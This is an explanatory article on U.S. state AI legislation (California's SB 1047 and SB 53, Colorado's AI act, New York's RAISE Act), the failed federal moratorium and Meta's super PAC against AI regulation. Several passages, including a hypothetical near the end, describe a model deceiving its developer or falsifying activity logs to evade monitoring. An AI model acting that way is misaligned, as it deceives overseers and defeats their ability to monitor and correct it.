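# The state AI bills at stake in Brian Baker's Meta super PAC campaign

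## Brian Baker's campaign and the first state AI bills of 2024

Brian Baker is a "longtime Republican operative", according to Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025). MediaPost's *Meta Launches National Super PAC To Fight AI Regulation* calls him a Trump advisor, but Axios does not. In September 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, chose Baker and the Democratic consulting firm Hilltop Public Solutions to run its American Technology Excellence Project, which has a budget in the tens of millions of dollars. The project is a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. It aims to help elect state politicians of both parties who favor AI.

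State legislatures mattered because they were acting on AI while Congress was passing very little. Meta counted 1,100 state proposals on technology policy in 2025, and bills tend to pass more easily in statehouses than in Washington. A company that dislikes a state law can try to change who sits in the legislature, or it can ask Congress for preemption, which means overriding state law with federal law. Two bills from 2024 shaped the dispute over state AI laws. California's bill covered frontier models, the very large general-purpose AI models that such laws define mainly by the computation used to train them. Colorado's covered AI of any size that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home.

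### What SB 1047 asked of developers

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and used more than $100 million of computing at average cloud prices. These figures imply a price of one dollar per 10^18 operations. Once computing became cheaper than that, a developer could pass 10^26 operations and still fall outside the bill because the computing cost $100 million or less. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the operations threshold by regulation, while the cost threshold would have changed only with inflation.

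The harms that the bill aimed at were extreme ones. A "critical harm" meant one of these, where the model caused it or materially enabled it:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
- casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
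- other harms of comparable severity.

Information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count, so a developer would not have been in breach if its chatbot repeated a public chemistry textbook.

Most of the duties applied before training began. The developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the capability for a "full shutdown", and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harms, including harms from later modifications, and when it would order a shutdown. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. The developer would publish a redacted copy, and the attorney general could request the full one.

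Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm, and keep records that would let a third party repeat the tests. The developer could not release the model if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained, but the bill set no numerical threshold for that risk. A court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care could consider the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how both compared with those of rival companies. From 2026 an independent auditor would check compliance every year, a senior executive would sign an annual statement, and the company would report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. The bill also protected whistleblowers and required large computing providers to identify customers who rented enough capacity to train a covered model.

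The attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training computation for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model just over the cost threshold, those maximums were about $10 million and $30 million. The penalties applied only where the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also seek damages, including punitive damages, and that part of the bill did not cap them.

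Wiener based his case for the bill on distrust of voluntary promises. The big AI companies had already told the White House and several foreign governments that they would test their models, but Wiener argued that nobody could know who would run those companies in five years or what profit pressures they would face, CalMatters reported in a story carried by Local News Matters (2024). He had no confidence that Congress would act. He answered warnings that companies would leave California by saying that the industry had made the same prediction about the state's 2018 privacy law and been wrong. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the bill, while the equally prominent Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposed it.

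### Meta's objection and the amendments

Google and OpenAI also fought the bill, but Meta had a particular reason to oppose it. Meta gives away its Llama models, so anyone can download the weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves) and fine-tune them, or adjust them with further training. By August 2024, users had downloaded Llama more than 300 million times. Meta argued that developers would stop releasing open models if the law could hold them responsible for whatever other people did with the code.

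Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, sent Wiener a five-page letter criticizing the bill in June 2024. He objected to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", as the Washington Examiner reported in *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, and complained that the bill would make companies meet testing standards that did not yet exist. The newspaper described the letter as Meta's first public attack on state AI regulation. Wiener replied that the bill did not cover startups or ban open-source releases.

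The liability worry had substance, because a company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for abuse and cut off a customer, and Meta can do neither with a copy on someone else's machine. That is also a fair argument for heavier testing before an open release, since the developer cannot undo it. Sherman's point about standards was harder to answer in 2024, because the bill required developers to take reasonable care in testing for catastrophic risks while, by his account, governments and companies were still working out which tests to use.

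Wiener amended the bill at least twice in response to such complaints. The June changes narrowed it to very large models, clarified who was liable for modified versions and addressed the shutdown problem for open models, according to MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes*. In the final text, the full shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controlled, so Meta would not have had to shut down a Llama model running in someone else's data center.

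The August changes went further, and several came from the AI company Anthropic. Developers now had to take "reasonable care" instead of providing the "reasonable assurance" of a model's safety that earlier drafts required, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence law, and a company can meet it even if something later goes wrong. Wiener also dropped both the threat of perjury charges over safety reports and the plan for a new state agency, though the bill kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models within an existing agency.

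The important change for open models was a $10 million threshold. Anyone who spent less than that on fine-tuning a covered model would not count as its developer, and the company that made the original would remain responsible, as Consumer Watchdog noted. This protected startups and researchers who build on Llama, but it did much less for Meta, which would shed responsibility for a modified model only if someone else had spent at least $10 million fine-tuning it. Meta would remain responsible for the cheap modifications that anybody can make, though it could still rely on the reasonable-care standard and on an exclusion for harms that its own creation or release of the model had not materially enabled.

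Read literally, the enrolled text's definition of a "covered model derivative" covers a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million, the reverse of how the press described the amendment. This was probably a drafting error, and no court ever had to resolve it.

Meta, Google and OpenAI stayed opposed, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The Assembly passed the bill on August 28, 2024, and the Senate gave its final approval the next day. Neither vote was close. The Senate voted 29–9, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

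### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. His main complaint was that the bill sorted models by size. A law that covers only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", Newsom (2024) wrote, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also faulted the bill for applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions without considering whether the model worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted any such law to be based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

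Meta got the result it wanted, but largely not for its own reasons. Newsom's message did not mention open models or liability for what others do with them. He did share Meta's concern for innovation, and his demand for better evidence is at least related to Sherman's complaint about missing standards. On the larger question, Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. A year later he signed a narrower successor, SB 53.

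California's governor vetoed SB 1047 almost exactly a year before Meta launched the PAC, so the bill cannot have been one of the PAC's targets, but it matters as a precedent. Lawmakers in the state with the most leading AI companies had passed a frontier safety bill by wide margins, over the objections of three of the largest, and only the veto stopped it. Meta plausibly concluded from this that it matters who holds state office, though the launch statements that Axios reported do not mention any bill.

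### Colorado's SB 24-205

Four months before Newsom faulted SB 1047 for ignoring how people use AI, Colorado adopted a law based entirely on how people use it. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) has no threshold for computation or training cost. It covers "high-risk" systems, meaning any AI system that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in making one. A consequential decision is one with a significant effect on a person's access to education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or on what that person pays for them. The act excludes spreadsheets, spell-checkers and similar tools unless somebody uses them to make such a decision.

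The act targets algorithmic discrimination, which means unlawful different treatment of a protected group, or an unlawful impact on it, that results from the use of an AI system. The discrimination need not be intentional. For example, a Denver employer with 300 staff might buy a tool that ranks job applicants and has learned from past hiring records to put older people near the bottom. The tool is high-risk because its ranking can affect who gets the job, so both the seller and the employer have duties under the act, even if neither intended the discrimination.

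The seller is the "developer" and must use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination from the tool's intended and contracted uses. It must give the employer a summary of the training data, the tool's known limitations, a description of its bias testing, and instructions for monitoring. It must also describe its high-risk systems on its website. If it learns that the tool has probably caused discrimination, it has 90 days to tell the attorney general and every employer it knows is using the tool.

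The employer, called the "deployer", has more duties. It owes the same reasonable care, and must run a risk management program and complete an impact assessment. The assessment is a written analysis of the tool's purpose, data, measured performance and discrimination risks, and of the steps taken against those risks. The employer must repeat it every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification to the tool. It must also tell applicants that it is using the tool before the tool helps make any decision. A rejected applicant is entitled to the main reasons, including how much the tool contributed and what data it used, and must have a chance to correct wrong data and appeal. A human must hear the appeal where that is technically feasible. A firm with fewer than 50 employees can be exempt from the risk program and the impact assessment on certain conditions, but it still owes applicants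 reasonable care and the required notices.

Only the attorney general can enforce the act. A rejected applicant cannot sue under it but can still use older discrimination laws. A company that has completed the required paperwork is presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general can rebut this with evidence. A company that finds and fixes its own violation also has a defense if it follows a recognized risk framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thought the enforcement provisions were "very weak" but the bill was as good as he could hope for. He traced the bill to model legislation from an HR technology company. Workday, which sells HR software, congratulated the governor on the law.

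Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed Colorado's AI bill on May 17, 2024, but asked lawmakers to change it. In a letter to them, he warned that a "patchwork" of state rules can hold back innovation and competition. This was an early version of the patchwork argument, the claim that differing state AI laws burden developers and weaken the United States against China, although the passages quoted in the press don't mention China. Polis also called for a federal approach that would "limit and preempt varied compliance burdens on innovators", in a passage quoted in R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates*. He made this request sixteen months before Meta launched the PAC.

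A week later, the technology trade groups TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and Chamber of Progress made the same point, joining more than a dozen other organizations in signing AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024). They objected that the legislature had rushed the bill through in under four weeks, that the attorney general's broad rulemaking power created uncertainty for businesses, and that existing discrimination law already protected Coloradans. A near-identical bill in Connecticut failed that month, leaving Colorado to act alone. Meta did not sign, so the letter is not evidence of Meta's own view of the act.

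The act was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. Lawmakers failed to agree on substantive changes in their regular 2025 session or in a special session that August, so they postponed the act, as The Colorado Sun (2025) reported. On August 28, 2025, Polis signed the delay to June 30, 2026. In 2026 he signed a law to replace the act.

Meta announced the PAC less than four weeks after the delay, when Colorado's act was still law and legislators were due to reconsider it in January. That made the act a far more plausible target than SB 1047. But Meta's spokesperson would not tell Axios which states the PAC would focus on first, so any link to Colorado at that point is inferred from the timing.

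## The failed federal moratorium and the launch of Meta's PAC in 2025

In the spring of 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws. The moratorium they proposed was a small part of the "big, beautiful" budget bill that President Donald Trump wanted to sign by July 4. The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 on May 22, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The House version would have barred Colorado from enforcing its AI act until 2035, and California and New York from enforcing any frontier-model laws they passed in the meantime.

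### What the House ban covered

Section 43201 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 1* would have barred states and localities from enforcing, for ten years, any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. States could have kept their AI laws and passed new ones, but they could not have enforced them during that period. The bill offered no federal rules to replace them.

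The term "automated decision system" was very broad, covering any process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling or data analytics that produced a score, classification or recommendation to replace or materially influence a human decision. It included the tools for ranking job applicants that Colorado's act regulates, but also a simple statistical formula that an insurer uses to score drivers.

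The moratorium's exceptions covered laws that made AI easier to deploy, general laws that treated AI like any other technology doing the same job, and any provision that carried a criminal penalty. A state could still have prosecuted someone for using AI to commit fraud. On the usual reading, it could also have applied its ordinary civil rights law to an employer whose software rejected older applicants. But Colorado could not have enforced its AI act, which relies on civil enforcement and requires impact assessments and notices specifically because a company uses AI.

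The usual reading was generous, because the bill joined its conditions with "and". A general law would have survived only if its primary purpose was also to facilitate AI, which is true of no civil rights law. This was probably careless drafting, and a state could have replied that a general law does not "regulate" AI. Still, the wording would have given companies an argument in court.

In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, later listed the laws she expected the moratorium to reach. Besides Colorado's act, she named Utah's and Maine's rules on telling people when they are talking to a chatbot, bans on rent-setting algorithms in Colorado and three cities, civil remedies for election deepfakes, and the right to opt out of automated profiling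 under 17 states' privacy laws. The moratorium's text supports most of these examples. She also argued that it would block decades-old limits on automatic dialing, but that claim is weaker because a machine that calls numbers and plays a recording doesn't obviously make or recommend a decision.

### Broadband money and the five-year compromise

Senate Republicans had to rework the House ban because they were using budget reconciliation. This process lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority, but the Byrd rule excludes provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. The House ban was unlikely to qualify, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes, and Republicans had 53 seats.

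On June 5, Ted Cruz of Texas, the Commerce Committee's chairman, tied the ban on state AI laws to federal broadband grants. His text, reproduced in full in the Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), kept the ten-year term but dropped the House's exception for criminal penalties. It added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program and denied BEAD money to any state that enforced its AI laws.

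Cruz and Cantwell disagreed about how much money the condition covered. Cruz described an "optional $500 million state AI program" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text*. Cantwell replied in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the condition applied to all $42.45 billion in the BEAD program. Her example was Utah, which had an AI disclosure law and a $317 million allocation that it had not yet committed to the companies that would build the networks. By her reading, Utah would have had to stop enforcing the law before it could commit the money. The June 5 wording supports her because it restricted all funds for carrying out "this section", meaning the statute that governs the whole program, and let federal officials take back existing grants from states that did not comply.

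The provision survived review under the Byrd rule, but it still needed Republican votes. Its most important Republican critic was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state's ELVIS Act protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices. At the end of June she and Cruz agreed to cut the ban to five years and to exempt state laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and a person's name, image, voice or likeness, provided these laws placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

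That proviso undid much of the concession. *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) pointed out that the ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, so its burden on AI is disproportionate almost by design. It concluded that the laws Blackburn wanted to protect would probably lose their protection, and that companies would sue to test this. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* argued instead that states were more likely to stretch the exemption by passing AI rules disguised as general laws. Both predictions could have come true, since a vague standard encourages evasion by states as well as lawsuits by companies.

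Child-safety groups sided with Arnold and Bullock. Common Sense Media and a coalition of more than 130 organizations opposed the deal, according to statements in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. The coalition objected that states would have to prove their child-safety laws met the new test. Blackburn backed out within about a day, citing "problems with the language". Cruz complained that "outside interests" had opposed the deal and said it could have "passed easily" with her support, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*. He added that Trump had called it "terrific".

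### The case for and against the pause

The best argument for a pause was that a developer releases the same model in every state, so a strict law in one large state can change the product for everyone. R Street argued that Congress should govern such a market, and that states would still have their consumer protection, civil rights and product recall laws, while injured people could still sue under common law. A five-year pause would have given Congress time to write national rules, but the bill didn't require Congress to write any, and the ban would have taken effect regardless.

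Opponents focused on that gap. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who joined bereaved parents in lobbying against the provision, called it "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity," PBS News reported. Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Trump's former press secretary, led a letter from most of the Republican governors. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents. More than 260 state legislators also wrote to Congress, MeriTalk reported.

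The attorneys general had a direct stake because they enforce these laws. Dozens of them were already suing Meta for allegedly designing its platforms to addict teenagers, and Cantwell warned that the "undue burden" test would give the company a new defense. It is uncertain whether a court would have accepted that defense, but the warning broadened the moratorium debate from AI developers to include children and social media.

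### The 99–1 vote

After the deal collapsed, Blackburn joined Cantwell on an amendment to strike the whole provision, section 40012. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 in the early hours of July 1, during a 27-hour session of amendment votes, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting no. The Senate then passed the budget bill 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie, and Trump signed it on July 4 without the moratorium, according to Inside Privacy.

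Preemption was far more popular than the tally makes it look. With every Democrat opposed, four of the 53 Republicans were enough to strike the provision. The other Republicans then could not save it, and voting to keep it would only have exposed them to attack at home. Cruz himself voted to strike it. The Ars Technica story *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* reported his admission that a lot of senators would rather have avoided the question.

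Many of the objections were also specific to this ban. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans wanted to keep their own states' AI laws or disliked the threat to broadband grants. Sen. Marsha Blackburn said in her office's *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) that she could not block the states "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and privacy. She was objecting to the timing, and accepted that federal law might eventually override state law. By December she was promoting "one rulebook" for AI in her office's *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

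The Senate never voted on the five-year version, so it is hard to say how many senators would have backed it. Cruz, who negotiated it, was guessing when he said it would have "passed easily."

### What Meta did about the moratorium

Meta's role is only partly documented. It spent $5.8 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, more than any other big technology company but less than the $8 million it had spent in the first, according to Axios (2025). Its disclosure for the quarter, which Quiver Quantitative reproduced, lists the budget bill by name and mentions "continued conversations on Artificial Intelligence", but it includes no position on the bill and does not mention the moratorium. The budget bill also rewrote much of the tax code, and Meta's filing lists corporate taxes too, so the entry alone is weak evidence that Meta lobbied on the moratorium.

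The Financial Times reported on June 18 that lobbyists for large technology companies were urging the Senate to pass the ten-year ban. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, but one lobbyist, Chip Pickering, spoke openly. Pickering, a former congressman who runs the trade association INCOMPAS, had lobbied for the proposal on behalf of members including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*. AppleInsider noted that none of the four companies would comment.

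Meta belonged to an association that lobbied for the moratorium, and it probably lobbied for it directly as well. It kept lobbying after the Senate vote, and on August 21 Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) named it among the companies pressing the White House and Congress to block state AI regulation.

### The launch of the PAC

On September 23, twelve weeks after the Senate vote, Meta announced the American Technology Excellence Project. The timing suggests that Meta had decided to seek from state legislatures what it had failed to get from Congress, although the reported statements do not mention the moratorium.

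Baker, who was to run the PAC with Hilltop Public Solutions, already knew the company. Mark Zuckerberg had hired him before the 2024 election to improve relations with Republican officials, according to a New York Times report cited by Quartz. Spokesperson Rachel Holland put the investment in the "tens of millions" of dollars and gave Axios three aims:

- promoting and defending American technology companies and their leadership;
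- advocating for progress in AI;
- putting parents in charge of how their children use apps and AI.

The PAC's aim of putting parents in charge is notable because concerns about child safety had just helped defeat the moratorium. TechCrunch's *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation as state policies mount* noted that Meta was also under scrutiny after leaked documents showed it had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic" chats with children. Meta did not say whether putting parents in charge meant supporting laws that require parental approval for apps, or opposing laws that restrict what chatbots may do regardless of what parents think.

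Brian Rice, Meta's vice president of public policy, said "a growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations" threatened American innovation and investment. Baker was more combative, calling for legislators "who will champion our tech future, not cede it to global adversaries" and promising to "fight to keep the US ahead of the curve".

In August, Meta had pledged tens of millions of dollars to a separate California PAC, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had announced a $100 million effort against strict AI regulation.

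### The patchwork argument and the 1,100 bills

Rice's complaint is partly reasonable. Suppose one state demands bias assessments, a second demands safety protocols, and a third defines the same terms differently and sets its own deadlines. A company that sells one product nationwide must meet every set of rules or build everything to the strictest. Large companies can afford the lawyers, but small ones may not be able to. The argument's final claim, that this burden would help China overtake the United States, is much harder to test, and neither Rice nor Baker offered evidence for it in the statements that Axios and Quartz published.

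Holland cited 1,100 state proposals from 2025. That figure covers bills introduced on technology policy in general, most of which never become law. In June, R Street wrote of "over 1,000 AI-related laws", which seems to confuse bills with laws.

Narrower counts are far smaller. Brookings analyzed about 260 state AI bills from 2025. IAPP tracks only bills that regulate private companies' use of AI in general. It had found 56 by July, six of which had passed, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025). The federation, which opposes the industry's campaign, also noted that some of the supposed 1,000 bills only fund AI programs or create task forces. The University of Florida counted 91 bills on transparency and labeling, a category that sounds like regulation of developers, but 11 of them dealt with elections and five with the government's own use of AI.

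The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that accepts some federal preemption, examined 276 enacted laws and found that only 33, from 12 states, had rules aimed at developers or deployers.

These counts measure different things, and IAPP's excludes laws on a single industry, even though they can be expensive for the companies in it. But by any of these counts, 1,100 appears to greatly exaggerate the number of laws an AI developer had to obey in September 2025. Two or three conflicting laws in big states would still be enough to create the patchwork problem Rice described, though anyone making that argument has to show that those particular laws conflict.

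Four measures were the obvious candidates, and on the day of the launch they stood as follows:

- **SB 1047** had been dead since Newsom's veto a year earlier.
- **SB 53** had passed California's legislature and awaited Newsom's signature.
- **The RAISE Act**, New York's bill on frontier models, had passed in June and awaited a decision by Governor Kathy Hochul.
- **Colorado's AI act** was law but, after the delay, would not take effect until June 30, 2026.

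Meta's announcement, as reported, named none of these measures. The PAC also could not have changed them by winning elections in November 2026, because Newsom and Hochul would have made their decisions by then and Colorado's act was due to take effect more than four months before the vote. Before the election, the PAC's money could influence these measures only through sitting politicians who wanted its support or feared its opposition. Legislators it helped elect could later amend whatever had become law or vote on the next round of bills.

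## What became law: SB 53, the RAISE Act and Colorado's replacement act

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, six days after Meta launched the PAC and exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Scott Wiener wrote both bills. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), Newsom convened a group of experts after the veto to work out how California should regulate frontier models, and the new bill drew on their report. SB 53 mostly requires AI companies to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, and leaves them to decide how much risk is too much.

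### What SB 53 requires

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any "frontier developer", meaning a person or company that has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It drops SB 1047's $100 million cost test. Most duties fall only on large frontier developers, those whose revenue, including their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Newsom had faulted SB 1047 for sorting models by size, which SB 53 still does. The legislature partly conceded his point in its findings, acknowledging that smaller companies' models may also become dangerous and may need another law.

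A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

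A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it deals with such risks. The act lists ten topics, including the capability thresholds at which the company considers a model dangerous, its use of outside evaluators, the security of its model weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company before release. But the act sets no thresholds of its own, so a company that chose lax ones and kept to them would probably comply. Cautious lawyers also have a reason to promise less, because a company that broke a strict promise could face a penalty. Publicity partly remedies this, since a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

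Every frontier developer must also publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model, with details such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

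A frontier developer of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. The definition is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury, and a catastrophic risk counts only once it has caused harm. The only incident that counts without any harm is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

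SB 53 bars companies from retaliating against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation, and it requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a danger must rely on California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

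Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation and apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents but face no fine under the act if they don't.

### What SB 53 dropped from SB 1047

SB 53 kept the published safety plan, the incident reports and the whistleblower protection. It dropped the duty to take reasonable care, the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, the full-shutdown capability, the independent audits, and the customer checks by large computing providers. As late as the summer of 2025, a draft still required annual audits starting in 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the bill's weakening to tech industry lobbying.

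The maximum penalties also became much smaller. SB 1047's rose with the cost of training the model, while SB 53's cap is the same regardless of that cost. But the attorney general can act earlier under SB 53, because a company can be penalized for failing to publish a document, without the harm, theft or imminent threat that SB 1047 required.

### The RAISE Act and its rewriting

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025. As passed, New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and cheaper models that a developer trained on the output of such a model. It defined a "large developer" as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models.

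That version barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The developer had to put appropriate safeguards in place and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It had 72 hours to report a "safety incident", a much broader term than California's. A failure of technical controls, an escape of model weights or autonomous behavior that no user had requested could all qualify, even if nobody was hurt, provided the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Penalties ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the attorney general could also seek an injunction.

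Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes that the legislature would pass the following year. She reportedly preferred a flat $1 million penalty, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amendment, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), became law on March 27, 2026. It repealed the whole article and replaced it with one that copies long passages of SB 53 almost word for word.

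The amended act defines a large frontier developer by the same $500 million revenue test as California's. The change helped companies with large training budgets and little revenue, which can now build the most expensive models without the duties of a large developer. It did not help Meta, whose revenue is far above the threshold. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It removed the ban on unreasonably risky deployment and the broad definition of a safety incident, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the core transparency requirements remained largely intact.

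New York kept the 72-hour deadline and added a permanent regulator, which California lacks. The new office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which also oversees the state's banks and insurers. It can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. Large frontier developers must register with the office and pay a proportionate share of its running costs. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

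### Where Meta stood

Meta's views on SB 53 and the RAISE Act are harder to establish than its views on SB 1047, which Rob Sherman set out in a signed letter. Winshell's account of lobbying on SB 53 covers the industry as a whole, so it doesn't show what Meta itself asked for. The Taiwanese journalist 張 (2026) wrote in *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* that Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lobbied against the RAISE Act for a year, then announced their support a month after Hochul signed it. 張 presents this as common knowledge and names no source, so it is weak evidence, though opposition would fit Meta's record on SB 1047.

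The lobbying by Meta's trade association INCOMPAS for the federal moratorium is better evidence, though indirect. But it concerned state AI laws in general and took place before either of these laws had its final text.

Meta got much of what it had wanted in 2024, when it objected to liability for open models. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act creates a claim for damages, requires a shutdown capability or forbids a release, although ordinary negligence law still applies. Publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it, so a new open frontier model from Meta would need a transparency report. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act was riskier for Meta because it banned dangerous deployments, but it held a developer responsible for harm by other people only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor and the harm was foreseeable and reasonably preventable.

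At a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, representatives of Meta and the three other companies would not promise to hold back a model that failed independent safety tests, 張 reported.

### One incident in two states

In September 2026 a White House official told *Newsday* that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). SB 53 and the RAISE Act are a good place to look for such a conflict because they cover the same companies and risks.

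Suppose a developer had $600 million in revenue last year and offers, in both California and New York, a model trained with 2×10^26 operations. Both states' laws class the developer as a large frontier developer. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, its engineers find that during ordinary use the model has been falsifying activity logs to evade monitoring, in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. This is a critical safety incident under the definition the two states share.

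| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report due | March 16 (15 days) | 9 a.m. on March 4 (72 hours) |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| Safety framework | Published | Published, "in detail" |
| Summaries of internal-use risks | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts |
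| Registration | None | Every two years, plus a share of the office's costs |
| Anonymous whistleblower channel | Required | Not required |
| Maximum penalty for not reporting | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York's reporting period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe one has, so a company can't delay the deadline by putting off a formal finding. California and New York require the same four things in a report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A company can therefore write one report by New York's deadline and send it to both states' offices.

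The two laws differ but do not conflict, so a company that meets the stricter rule on each point complies with both. The extra work is a registration, a fee, a whistleblower channel and a second copy of a form. The penalty for missing California's deadline would be at most about 0.17 percent of this company's revenue. Costs on this scale seem unlikely to decide a race with China.

The original RAISE Act would have better supported the patchwork argument. A company operating under both states' laws would have had to work out whether its training run had cost more than $100 million, a test California doesn't use, and apply a different definition of an incident. New York would also have banned risky deployment, while California had no such ban. Hochul's amendment removed most of these differences. OpenAI and Anthropic told the New York Times that similar laws in two large states were good for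 the policy environment, according to 張.

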